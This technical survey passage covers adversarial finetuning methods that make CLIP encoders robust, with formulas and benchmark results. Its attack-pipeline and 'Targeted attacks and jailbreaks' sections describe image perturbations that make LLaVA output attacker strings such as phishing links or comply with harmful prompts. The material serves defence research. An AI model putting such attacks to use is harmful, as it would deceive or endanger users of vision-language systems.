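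Even finetuning on clean images can damage accuracy elsewhere. When Xing and colleagues finetuned CLIP on 100,000 labelled ImageNet images, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.75% to 67.19%, but its average over 14 other datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%. The same number of captioned web images left both figures almost unchanged. Adversarial finetuning with TeCoA, the basic method, lowered the 14-dataset average to 51.35%. (That run used all of ImageNet, so the attack may not account for the whole difference.)

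### The TeCoA loss and its list of class names

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2023. Let $f$ be the image encoder and $s_k$ the frozen text embedding of a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for class $k$. For an adversarial image $x'$ with correct class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x'),s_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(\cos(f(x'),s_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

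PGD finds $x'$ by increasing this loss. The temperature $\tau$ comes from CLIP's pretraining and is 0.01, so if one class's similarity is 0.05 higher than another's, its probability is about 148 times as high.

Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, credit TeCoA with preserving the match between images and texts, which adversarial training on class labels alone destroys. Despite the word "contrastive" in TeCoA's full name, its loss is ordinary cross-entropy with text embeddings as the final layer, and it preserves the match only for the class names used in training.

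An invented example shows how finetuning can harm classes that are not on the list of names. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the list has two names, "dog" at $(1,0,0)$ and "cat" at $(0,1,0)$. A training photograph of a husky has the embedding $(0.8,0,0.6)$, where the third coordinate records how wolf-like the animal looks. Moving this embedding to $(1,0,0)$ raises its similarity to "dog" from 0.8 to 1 and leaves its similarity to "cat" at 0, so the loss falls. But an encoder that learns to drop the third coordinate for huskies may also drop it for wolves. If the name "wolf" lies at $(0.8,0,0.6)$, a wolf photograph with that same embedding would also move to $(1,0,0)$. Its similarity to "wolf" would fall from 1 to 0.8, and its similarity to "dog" would rise from 0.8 to 1. This error does not affect the training loss, because "wolf" is not on the list.

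The number of class names matters too. Most of these studies use ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP whose embeddings have 512 coordinates. The 200 class names of Tiny ImageNet differ from one another in at most 199 independent directions, so at least 313 directions have no effect on the class probabilities. ImageNet's 1,000 names could differ in all 512 directions, though very unevenly.

### PMG-AFT: two branches and three loss terms

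PMG-AFT adds a frozen copy of the original CLIP to limit this damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, divide training into a robustness branch, which uses the TeCoA loss, and a generalisation branch, which compares the finetuned network with the original. A third term compares the finetuned network's own outputs on adversarial and clean images. Writing $P$ for the finetuned network's probabilities over the class names and $P^0$ for the original's, the total loss is

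$$L=-\log P_y(x')+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P^0(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x')\,\|\,P(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=\beta=1 .$$

Wang and colleagues call the terms $L_{\text{robust}}$, $L_{\text{general}}$ and $L_{\text{clean}}$. Suppose there are two classes, and the finetuned network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on the adversarial image and 0.9 on the clean one. The guidance then depends on how well the original model withstands the attack.

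| Term | Compared with the finetuned output on $x'$ | Original gives 0.7 to the correct class | Original gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{robust}}$ | Correct label | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| $L_{\text{general}}$ | Original's output on $x'$ | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| $L_{\text{clean}}$ | Finetuned output on $x$ | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Total | | 0.84 | 1.57 |

In the last column, the attack fools the original model, so $L_{\text{general}}$ pulls the finetuned network towards the wrong class. ARREST avoids this by giving its reference model the clean image. In PMG-AFT, the two networks start out identical, so early attacks fool both. But PGD always targets the finetuned network, so the original may resist more of the attacks as the two diverge.

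Wang and colleagues finetuned on Tiny ImageNet and averaged accuracy over 16 datasets, including Tiny ImageNet itself. They measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98% | 17.38% |
| TeCoA | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| TeCoA + $L_{\text{general}}$ | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| TeCoA + $L_{\text{general}}$ + $L_{\text{clean}}$ | 55.72% | 32.04% |

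Guidance from the original model recovers most of the lost clean accuracy but adds only 1.5 points of robustness. Adding $L_{\text{clean}}$, which resembles the TRADES penalty and needs no second network, raises robustness by another 3.6 points but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Clean accuracy may fall because the penalty also pulls the clean prediction towards the adversarial one. AR-AT uses a stop-gradient to address this problem.

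Wang and colleagues' PGD figures are probably too high. AutoAttack lowers PMG-AFT to 17.91% and TeCoA to 10.33% in their study, but it lowered each by less than two points in Xing and colleagues' rerun on ImageNet. Undefended CLIP keeps 17.38% accuracy under Wang and colleagues' PGD and only 3.06% under Xing and colleagues'. PMG-AFT beats TeCoA in both studies, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the setup.

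### TGA-ZSR: matching attention maps

TGA-ZSR applies the guidance inside the image encoder. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, noticed that an attack often moves the image regions that best match the text onto the background or another object. To make a map of these regions, they take the encoder's features for each patch of the image and compute their dot product with the text embedding of the correct class. With $A$ for the finetuned network's map and $A^0$ for the original's, the loss is

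$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\|A(x')-A^0(x)\|_2+\beta\,\|A(x)-A^0(x)\|_2 .$$

Both penalties use the original model's map of the clean image as their target, so an attack cannot corrupt it. But each patch contributes only one number, which measures how well it matches one class name, so the features that distinguish unlisted classes can still change.

### AGFT: the original's predictions in place of labels

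Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, removed the labels altogether. AGFT still needs a list of class names, but the target for each adversarial image is the distribution that the original CLIP, $f_0$, gives the clean one:

$$q_k=\frac{\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),s_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\gamma\cos(f_0(x),s_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad \gamma=0.4,\quad \tau=1/180 .$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between $q$ and the finetuned network's probabilities for $x'$. Those probabilities use the same $\tau$ without the factor $\gamma$, so the finetuned network matches the target when the gaps between its similarities are 40% as large as the original's. An image's highest similarity exceeds its mean similarity by 0.075 on average in the original CLIP and by 0.029 after AGFT, which is 39% as much. The encoder can become less sensitive to small changes while the order of the classes stays the same.

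Cui and colleagues finetuned CLIP on ImageNet with four methods at a perturbation size of 1/255 and averaged the results over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. The last column uses only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the automatic versions of PGD.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Two AutoAttack components |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.93% | 38.51% | 37.01% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.23% | 41.66% | 40.09% |
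| TGA-ZSR | 55.07% | 40.84% | 39.90% |
| AGFT | 61.35% | 46.57% | 42.81% |

AGFT has the highest clean and robust accuracy, although its lead over PMG-AFT falls from 4.9 points under PGD to 2.7 under the stronger attacks. Most of the gain comes from the soft targets. With $\gamma=1$ and CLIP's own temperature, AGFT already reaches 60.97% clean and 45.07% PGD accuracy. An epoch of AGFT takes 26 minutes, compared with 23 for TeCoA, 34 for PMG-AFT and 40 for TGA-ZSR.

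The comparison appears reasonably fair at this budget, since Cui and colleagues retuned the learning rates of PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR for ImageNet. They seem to have judged all the settings on the same 15 datasets used for the final comparison. At 4/255, their PMG-AFT baseline is doubtful. It reached 34.58% clean and 6.69% PGD accuracy, both lower than TeCoA's, but a later paper by three of the same researchers reports 42.01% and 17.59% for PMG-AFT on a similar set of datasets.

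TGA-ZSR's result conflicts with the 0.07% that Xing and colleagues found under the full AutoAttack. The two attacks that Cui and colleagues left out might explain the difference, but each team also trained its own copy of the network. The collapse to 0.07% therefore needs an independent check before it can be attributed to TGA-ZSR in general. The evidence that TGA-ZSR transfers poorly is clearer. In Cui and colleagues' tests, it was the most accurate of the four on ImageNet (70.96% clean, 52.80% robust) but had the lowest clean average.

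### Logits or features?

PMG-AFT and AGFT constrain the match between an image and a list of texts, whereas ARREST constrains the representation itself. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, compared the two kinds of constraint mathematically. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the finetuned network's normalised embedding of $x'$ and the original's embedding of $x$. A squared feature penalty is $\|\Delta r\|_2^2$, which treats every direction alike. For small changes, matching the original's probabilities $p$ gives approximately

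$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta r\big)^2 .$$

Logit guidance penalises feature changes along the direction between each pair of class names, weighted by how probable both classes are under the original model. In the husky example, the original model gives "cat" a probability of practically zero, and the direction from "cat" to "dog" has no third coordinate anyway. Moving the husky from $(0.8,0,0.6)$ to $(1,0,0)$ therefore incurs almost no penalty under logit guidance, while the feature penalty is $0.2^2+0.6^2=0.40$. By this reasoning, feature guidance should protect unlisted classes better, though it also restricts directions that no useful text depends on.

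Wang and colleagues tried different distances at the output and at what they call the penultimate feature layer. Matching outputs with the KL divergence gave the best clean and robust accuracy. Xing and colleagues cite this as evidence that feature regularisation brings no gain, but found that it helped in their own method, AdvFLYP.

AdvFLYP finetunes on a million image–caption pairs from the web and uses CLIP's pretraining objective. In a batch of 256 pairs, the attack perturbs all the images together to spoil the matching, and the encoder learns to match each perturbed image with its own caption. Its logit penalty makes the same two comparisons as PMG-AFT, but over the captions in the batch. Its feature penalty makes those comparisons between normalised embeddings:

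$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\|r(x_i')-r_0(x_i')\|_2+\|r(x_i')-r(x_i)\|_2\Big),$$

where $r$ and $r_0$ are the embeddings from the finetuned and original encoders. Xing and colleagues also added both penalties to TeCoA on ImageNet. The table sets all three experiments side by side, with changes from the unregularised method in brackets. Robust accuracy at 1/255 is under ten-step PGD for Wang and colleagues and AutoAttack for Xing and colleagues.

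| Experiment | Penalty | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: TeCoA, Tiny ImageNet | None | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| | Logits, KL | 55.71% (+8.7) | 31.95% (+5.0) |
| | Logits, Euclidean | 48.21% (+1.2) | 27.23% (+0.3) |
| | Features, Euclidean | 38.32% (−8.7) | 22.90% (−4.1) |
| | Features, cosine | 52.98% (+6.0) | 24.53% (−2.4) |
| Xing and colleagues: TeCoA, ImageNet | None | 51.35% | 32.17% |
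| | Logits | 54.25% (+2.9) | 33.89% (+1.7) |
| | Features | 52.31% (+1.0) | 32.94% (+0.8) |
| | Both | 54.22% (+2.9) | 33.88% (+1.7) |
| Xing and colleagues: AdvFLYP, web pairs | None | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| | Logits | 53.86% (−0.4) | 37.40% (+2.5) |
| | Features | 57.50% (+3.2) | 35.01% (+0.1) |
| | Both | 55.84% (+1.6) | 37.74% (+2.8) |

The disagreement is smaller than Xing and colleagues suggest. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the cosine feature penalty raised clean accuracy by six points over TeCoA and lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Across the three experiments, feature penalties raised clean accuracy in every case except the Euclidean version, and at best did little for robustness. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), FARE, which matches embeddings without labels, also had much higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on unseen datasets and slightly lower robustness. ARREST's comparison on CIFAR-10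 is an exception, because matching representations improved both clean and robust accuracy more than matching logits did.

Logit penalties raised robust accuracy in every case. They raised clean accuracy with TeCoA but slightly lowered it with AdvFLYP.

### What might explain the disagreement

The feature penalty gave different results in the two TeCoA experiments, so web data and the contrastive loss can't explain all of the difference. Robust accuracy fell by 2.4 points with Wang and colleagues' cosine penalty and rose by 0.8 with Xing and colleagues' penalty. The training sets differ, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) warns that a setup developed on Tiny ImageNet performs worse when used unchanged on ImageNet. The penalised layers may differ too, since Wang and colleagues' "penultimate feature layer" could be the final embedding or the activations just before it.

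The strength of the penalty may matter as much as the layer. Wang and colleagues do not mention retuning the weights when they changed the distance. Xing and colleagues gave both penalties a weight of 1, but equal weights do not make the penalties equally strong. The logit penalty as written in both papers also omits CLIP's temperature. By the approximation above, including a temperature of 0.01 would make the penalty thousands of times larger, unless one class has nearly all the probability. A fair comparison would vary each weight and plot clean against robust accuracy, which neither paper does.

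A lower learning rate by itself keeps the finetuned network closer to the original, which leaves less drift for a penalty to prevent. When Cui and colleagues retuned PMG-AFT for their AGFT comparison, lowering the rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 raised clean accuracy from 53.87% to 59.77% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. A penalty could therefore seem useful at a high learning rate and unnecessary at a low one.

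Data and loss may explain the remaining difference, which is between Xing and colleagues' own two experiments. They argue that attacking noisy web images through the contrastive loss distorts embeddings more than attacking ImageNet images through class labels, leaving more distortion for a feature penalty to repair. On 256 ImageNet images, they measured an average angle between clean and adversarial embeddings of 34° in the original CLIP, 6.8° after AdvFLYP and 5.6° after AdvFLYP with both penalties. But they give no angle for TeCoA, so these measurements can't test their argument. The small drop from 6.8° to 5.6° also does little to explain why clean accuracy rose.

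Another possibility is that captions already provide some of the information that TeCoA gets from logit guidance. TeCoA pulls every image of a dog towards the same sentence, and the original model's probabilities restore some information about how each dog resembles other classes. A caption describes the individual image, so AdvFLYP may have less of this information to recover. That would explain why the logit penalty no longer raises clean accuracy, but not why the feature penalty helps more.

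Xing and colleagues nearly separated the effect of the training data from that of the text. They used another model to caption every ImageNet image, then ran AdvFLYP with both penalties on the captioned images. Its AutoAttack accuracy over 14 datasets was 36.93%, compared with 33.89% for PMG-AFT and 37.74% for AdvFLYP on web pairs. Contrastive training on ImageNet with class names alone did no better than TeCoA (31.23% against 32.17%), so the benefit seems to require varied text. They report only the combined penalties on captioned ImageNet, and testing each one separately would show whether noisy web images matter.

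### ImageNet accuracy and transfer

The finetuning data also affects which method looks more robust. Xing and colleagues compared PMG-AFT, finetuned on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP with both penalties. They tested on ImageNet and four variants with overlapping classes but different images, such as sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions. They measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

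| Test data | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust | AdvFLYP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.74% | 52.43% | 39.42% | 31.15% |
| Average of the four variants | 32.66% | 33.29% | 19.66% | 20.64% |

PMG-AFT leads by eight points on ImageNet but trails by one point on the variants. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that PMG-AFT has partly memorised ImageNet, and its clean accuracy there is indeed two points above the original CLIP's. But it still transfers well, since it trails by only a point on images unlike its training data. If ImageNet counts as a fifth dataset, PMG-AFT has the higher robust average, 23.6% against 22.7%.

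### Weighting the directions of a feature penalty

If features cover too many directions and logits too few, a penalty could cover every direction but weight some more heavily. Cui, Guan and Zhang's method, TRAG, derives these weights from the text encoder. For each text in a known set, it measures how the text's embedding moves when the numbers representing its words change slightly. Directions in which the embedding moves easily probably correspond to small changes of meaning, so TRAG penalises image embeddings more for moving along them. For each training image, it combines the weights of the texts that the original CLIP scores as most relevant.

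In a comparison at 2/255 over 16 datasets, TRAG averaged 59.60% clean and 35.09% robust accuracy. AGFT averaged 56.35% and 33.60%, and PMG-AFT averaged 54.08% and 31.99%. The 16 datasets include ImageNet, on which all three had trained. Without it, TRAG's lead over AGFT falls from 3.3 to 2.7 points on clean images and from 1.5 to 1.0 under attack. The weighting may account for only part of that lead, because TRAG trains on ImageNet labels and AGFT does not.

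## FARE and LORE: keeping CLIP's image embeddings close to the original without labels

TeCoA, PMG-AFT, AGFT and TRAG all finetune CLIP using texts, usually a list of class names. FARE (finetuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs only images. Its entire loss is the distance between image embeddings, rather than a classification loss like TeCoA's with that distance added as a penalty. LORE (Lagrangian-optimised robust embeddings) keeps FARE's loss and limits how far the embedding of a clean image may move.

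### The FARE loss

Let $f$ be the image encoder during finetuning and $f_0$ the frozen original. For an image $x$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the finetuned encoder's embedding farthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. The trainer then updates the finetuned encoder to reduce that distance. As in ARREST, the target comes from the clean image.

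Like ARREST's distance penalty, this one term helps both robustness and clean accuracy. The attacker can choose $\delta=0$, so the maximum is at least the squared distance between the new and original embeddings of the clean image. If the loss for an image is 0.04, its clean embedding has moved by at most 0.2. Every attacked embedding also lies within 0.2 of the original clean embedding, so by the triangle inequality an attack can move the new encoder's output by at most 0.4.

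The loss also preserves the length of the embedding, which does not affect the cosine similarity used in TeCoA. Changes in length do no harm in zero-shot classification, but they can harm vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. These models pass the image encoder's raw output to a language model through a connection trained on the original CLIP's output. An encoder that preserves both the direction and the length of that output can replace the original without any retraining.

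FARE constrains only part of what these models use. CLIP's vision transformer produces one vector for each image patch and another, the class token, for the whole image. FARE's loss covers only the class token, whereas LLaVA uses the vectors of all tokens from one layer earlier. Schlarmann and colleagues found that including every token in the loss took more memory and computation without improving results. Preserving the class token therefore seems to preserve the patch vectors well enough, although the loss does not guarantee this.

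They also tried the sum of absolute differences in place of the squared distance and got nearly the same accuracies. Both distances penalise changes in the embedding's length, so this comparison does not show how much length matters.

### Training and embedding drift

The main experiments use ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues finetuned it with FARE for two epochs on ImageNet images without their labels, using ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They trained TeCoA the same way but with labels, and trained each method with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The number in a name gives the budget, so FARE-2 is FARE trained at 2/255.

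The settings do not seem to disadvantage TeCoA. On the smaller ViT-B/32, TeCoA trained with these settings averaged 53.1% clean accuracy on 13 unseen datasets, compared with 50.3% for the network that TeCoA's developers released. Both had 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255.

To measure drift, Schlarmann and colleagues computed the average squared distance from the original clean embedding for 500 ImageNet images.

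| Encoder | Clean image | Image attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moves a clean image's embedding farther than an attack moves FARE's embedding. Some of TeCoA's distance may be a change in the embedding's length, which zero-shot classification ignores, so the figures can exaggerate the damage to classification. For FARE, a larger training budget brings attacked embeddings closer to the target but moves clean ones farther away, so the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy also appears in the embeddings.

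### A bound on image–text similarity

Schlarmann and colleagues prove that a small Euclidean distance keeps an image's cosine similarity to every text embedding $s$ close to its original value:

$$\big|\cos(f(x),s)-\cos(f_0(x),s)\big|\;\le\;\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\,\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|f(x)-f_0(x)\big\|_2 .$$

Write $u$ for the original embedding and $v$ for the new one. The proof has three steps.

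1. The difference between the two cosines is the dot product of a unit vector (the normalised text embedding) with $u/\|u\|-v/\|v\|$. It cannot exceed the length of that second vector.
2. Adding and subtracting $v/\|u\|$ splits the vector into $(u-v)/\|u\|$, which reflects the movement of the embedding, and $v\,(1/\|u\|-1/\|v\|)$, which reflects its change of length.
3. The length of the second part is $\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|/\|u\|$. Two vectors cannot differ in length by more than the distance between them, so each part is at most $\|u-v\|/\|u\|$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the other half of the minimum.

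Suppose finetuning moves an embedding from $(8,6)$, which has length 10, to $(8,5)$. The distance is 1 and the bound is $2\times1/10=0.2$. For a text embedding at $(0,1)$, the similarity falls from 0.600 to 0.530, a change of 0.070. For small movements, the bound is about twice as large as necessary, because moving a vector by a tenth of its length changes its similarity to any text by at most about 0.10.

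The theorem explains why keeping the embeddings close to the original is enough to preserve predictions, but the trained encoders may not be close enough for it to guarantee this. AGFT reports that in the original CLIP, an image's highest similarity exceeds its average similarity by only 0.075. FARE-2's average squared drift of 32.7 corresponds to a distance of about 5.7, so the theorem's bound on the change in similarity is below 0.075 only if the embeddings are longer than about 150.

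### The attack pipeline for vision-language models

An attack on LLaVA or OpenFlamingo changes the image to make the full model, encoder and language model together, generate a bad answer. An image has many acceptable captions, so if an attack makes one less likely, the model may still generate another. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore attack several reference answers in turn, and use the most computation on the images that are hardest to attack.

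1. Take one of the five captions that people wrote for an image, and run 100 iterations of APGD (AutoAttack's PGD with an automatic step size) to make that caption less likely. Use half-precision arithmetic to save time.
2. Score the caption that the model now produces. Stop attacking the image if its score has fallen below a threshold, which is less than 10% of LLaVA's original performance.
3. Repeat the attack with the other captions.
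4. For images that still score above the threshold, start from the most damaging perturbation so far and attack again in single precision, which is slower but stronger.

For questions about images, the pipeline uses the five most frequent of ten human answers and stops only when the score is zero. It also tries to make the model answer "Maybe" and, on one of the two question datasets, "Word".

An earlier attack by two of the same researchers used single precision throughout. On 200 COCO images at 2/255, OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 had a caption score of 67.9 under that attack and 30.4 under the new pipeline. The new pipeline took 40 minutes on average across settings, while the old one took more than five hours. As with image classifiers, a weak attack could have made the defence look about twice as robust.

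### Results in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

The evaluation covers two captioning datasets (COCO and Flickr30k) and two question-answering datasets (VQAv2 and TextVQA). The attacks use 500 images from each. Captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100, and answers are scored by accuracy. The table gives the average of the four scores for LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B.

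| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

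TeCoA-2 lowers LLaVA's clean score by 14.6 points, while FARE-2 lowers it by 5.1. FARE is also more robust at the same training budget. FARE-4 scores higher than TeCoA-2 in every column, so it is better however one weighs clean performance against robustness.

Most of FARE-2's lead over TeCoA-2 under attack comes from captioning. At 2/255, FARE-2 is ahead by 9.4 points on COCO and 6.3 on Flickr30k, but by only 2.6 on TextVQA and 1.1 on VQAv2. Part of the captioning lead is there because FARE-2's captions are also better on clean images. Under attack, FARE-2 keeps 49% of its clean COCO score and TeCoA-2 keeps 45%. On VQAv2, TeCoA-2 keeps slightly more (51% against 49%).

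The robust encoders also help against attacks designed for a different model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo have different language models but the same image encoder, and COCO images that Schlarmann and colleagues altered to fool OpenFlamingo also lowered LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 25.5. An attacker can therefore harm a private model by attacking a public one with the same encoder. The private model's owner can prevent this by replacing the encoder. With FARE-2 as its encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the altered images.

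FARE also lowers performance less than TeCoA does on other clean tasks. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image, LLaVA's F1 score (which penalises both missed and invented objects) is 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE-2 and 75.9 with TeCoA-2. On science questions with images, accuracy with the same three encoders is 64.5%, 63.4% and 61.1%.

### Targeted attacks and jailbreaks

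A targeted attack tries to make the model output an exact string, such as a link to a phishing site. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 25 images with each of six strings, using 10,000 APGD iterations. LLaVA with the original encoder produced the attacker's string in all 150 attacks at both 2/255 and 4/255. It never did so at 2/255 with any of the four robust encoders. At 4/255, the attack succeeded five times against TeCoA-2, three times against FARE-2 and never against TeCoA-4 or FARE-4.

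Zero successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Only exact matches count as successes, so an attack that produces a misleading paraphrase would count as a failure. The number of iterations mattered a great deal, since with 500 iterations the attack succeeded against even the original encoder only 59.3% of the time at 2/255.

Attackers can also use images to jailbreak a model, making it comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful prompts when the image was unaltered and 36 when an attacker could change it by up to 64/255. Compliance rose from 13 to 23 with FARE-4 and from 14 to 23 with TeCoA-4. The robust encoders thus reduce the effect of altering the image, but they don't stop harmful prompts that succeed without alteration. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may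 overestimate robustness.

### Zero-shot classification

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 datasets that the encoders were not trained on. Robust accuracy is measured on 1,000 images per dataset with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
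| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, where it was trained with labels. On the other datasets, FARE has about seven points more clean accuracy at each training budget. The two methods are within half a point of each other against attacks at the training budget. FARE is more robust to weaker attacks (45.9% versus 42.3%) but clearly less robust to stronger ones (20.5% versus 27.0%). The smaller ViT-B/32 encoders, trained at 1/255, fit the same pattern. FARE and TeCoA reached 38.0% and 38.2% at that budget, but 20.1% and 26.6% at 2/255.

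FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 depends on a single dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image. FARE-4's accuracy there is 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under both attacks. One would expect these results from an encoder that puts nearly every image in the same class, which makes it robust but useless for telling the classes apart. Without PCAM, FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 both average 31% at 4/255.

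Other teams have confirmed FARE's high clean accuracy but often found it less robust than other methods. Xing and colleagues measured 59.45% clean accuracy over their 14 datasets, about eight points above TeCoA. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), FARE had the highest clean accuracy among the robust methods, but the new method, SAFT-L, beat it by 17.46% in average robustness on 15 unseen datasets at 1/255. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), FARE-4 had 41.01% clean accuracy on pictures of flowers and 0.62% robust accuracy at 4/255, while TeCoA-4 had 27.78% and 3.88%.

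Both comparisons that found FARE much less robust used Tiny ImageNet for finetuning. FARE may need more varied images than TeCoA because it has to learn an entire embedding for each image, not just a class, but no one has isolated the effect of the training set. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats the two losses as complementary. Its method, CARE, trains a FARE encoder and a TeCoA encoder as experts alongside a third network, all starting from the same pretrained encoder.

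### LEAF: the same loss for the text encoder

An attacker can also alter the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) applies FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, keeps the embedding of a misspelt sentence close to the original encoder's embedding of the correct one. LEAF trains with a perturbation budget of one, meaning that the attacker may insert, delete or replace a single character.

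PGD does not work on characters, because they cannot change by small amounts. LEAF's attack instead tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence, keeps the position where the loss is highest, and then tries 50 random characters there. This takes 3.2 seconds for a batch of 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for the strongest attack considered for training. The networks were almost equally robust after one epoch of training with either attack (59.8% and 60.2%).

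They also forbid changes that create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning, so the embedding should change too. Without that rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, because the class names go through the same text encoder.

The final model combines a FARE image encoder with a LEAF text encoder. Its accuracy at classifying news articles by topic under a one-character attack is 63.2%, compared with 44.5% for FARE with the original text encoder. Clean ImageNet accuracy falls from 74.7% to 72.6%, and robust ImageNet accuracy at 2/255 falls from 47.6% to 46.0%. Training on a single random change per sentence, without an attack, raised robust accuracy on news articles by 9.9 points, more than half of the final model's gain.

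Abad Rocamora and colleagues could train the image and text encoders separately because each is trained to keep its embeddings close to those of the original CLIP, whose image and text embeddings already match. They did not test an attacker who alters the image and the text together.

### Why clean embeddings drift under FARE

In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) report that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in finetuning at large training budgets such as 8/255 and 10/255, and that the encoder may never recover the lost accuracy. They tried adding a penalty $\lambda\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$ on the movement of clean embeddings, but across a range of fixed weights $\lambda$, gains in robustness still came with large losses in clean accuracy.

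A small example shows why clean embeddings move even though FARE's loss covers them. Suppose an image has a sturdy feature with value 8 and a fragile one with value 6, and the original embedding is $(8,6)$. The attacker cannot affect the sturdy feature but can flip the sign of the fragile one. The finetuned encoder multiplies the fragile feature by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, so the clean embedding is $(8,6w)$ and the attacked one is $(8,-6w)$. Their squared distances from the target are

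$$\text{clean: } 36(1-w)^2,\qquad \text{attacked: } 36(1+w)^2 .$$

FARE's loss is the larger of the two distances, which is always the attacked distance. Training therefore lowers $w$ from 1 to 0, which reduces the loss from 144 to 36. This moves the clean embedding from $(8,6)$ to $(8,0)$, so the encoder loses a feature that may distinguish a husky from a wolf. The loss limits how far the clean embedding can move, but doesn't penalise movement within that limit.

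### LORE's constraint and its multiplier

LORE sets the limit on clean movement separately:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

for almost every image $x$. The parameter $\rho$ is a fraction of the embedding's squared length. At $\rho=0.1$, a clean embedding may move by $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of its length. In the example, the original squared length is 100, so the limit is 10. That keeps $w$ at 0.473 or more and preserves almost half of the fragile feature.

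Gradient descent cannot enforce a limit directly. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a price, $\lambda$, for each unit by which the encoder exceeds it:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2+\lambda(x)\Big(\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2^2-\rho\,\|f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big).$$

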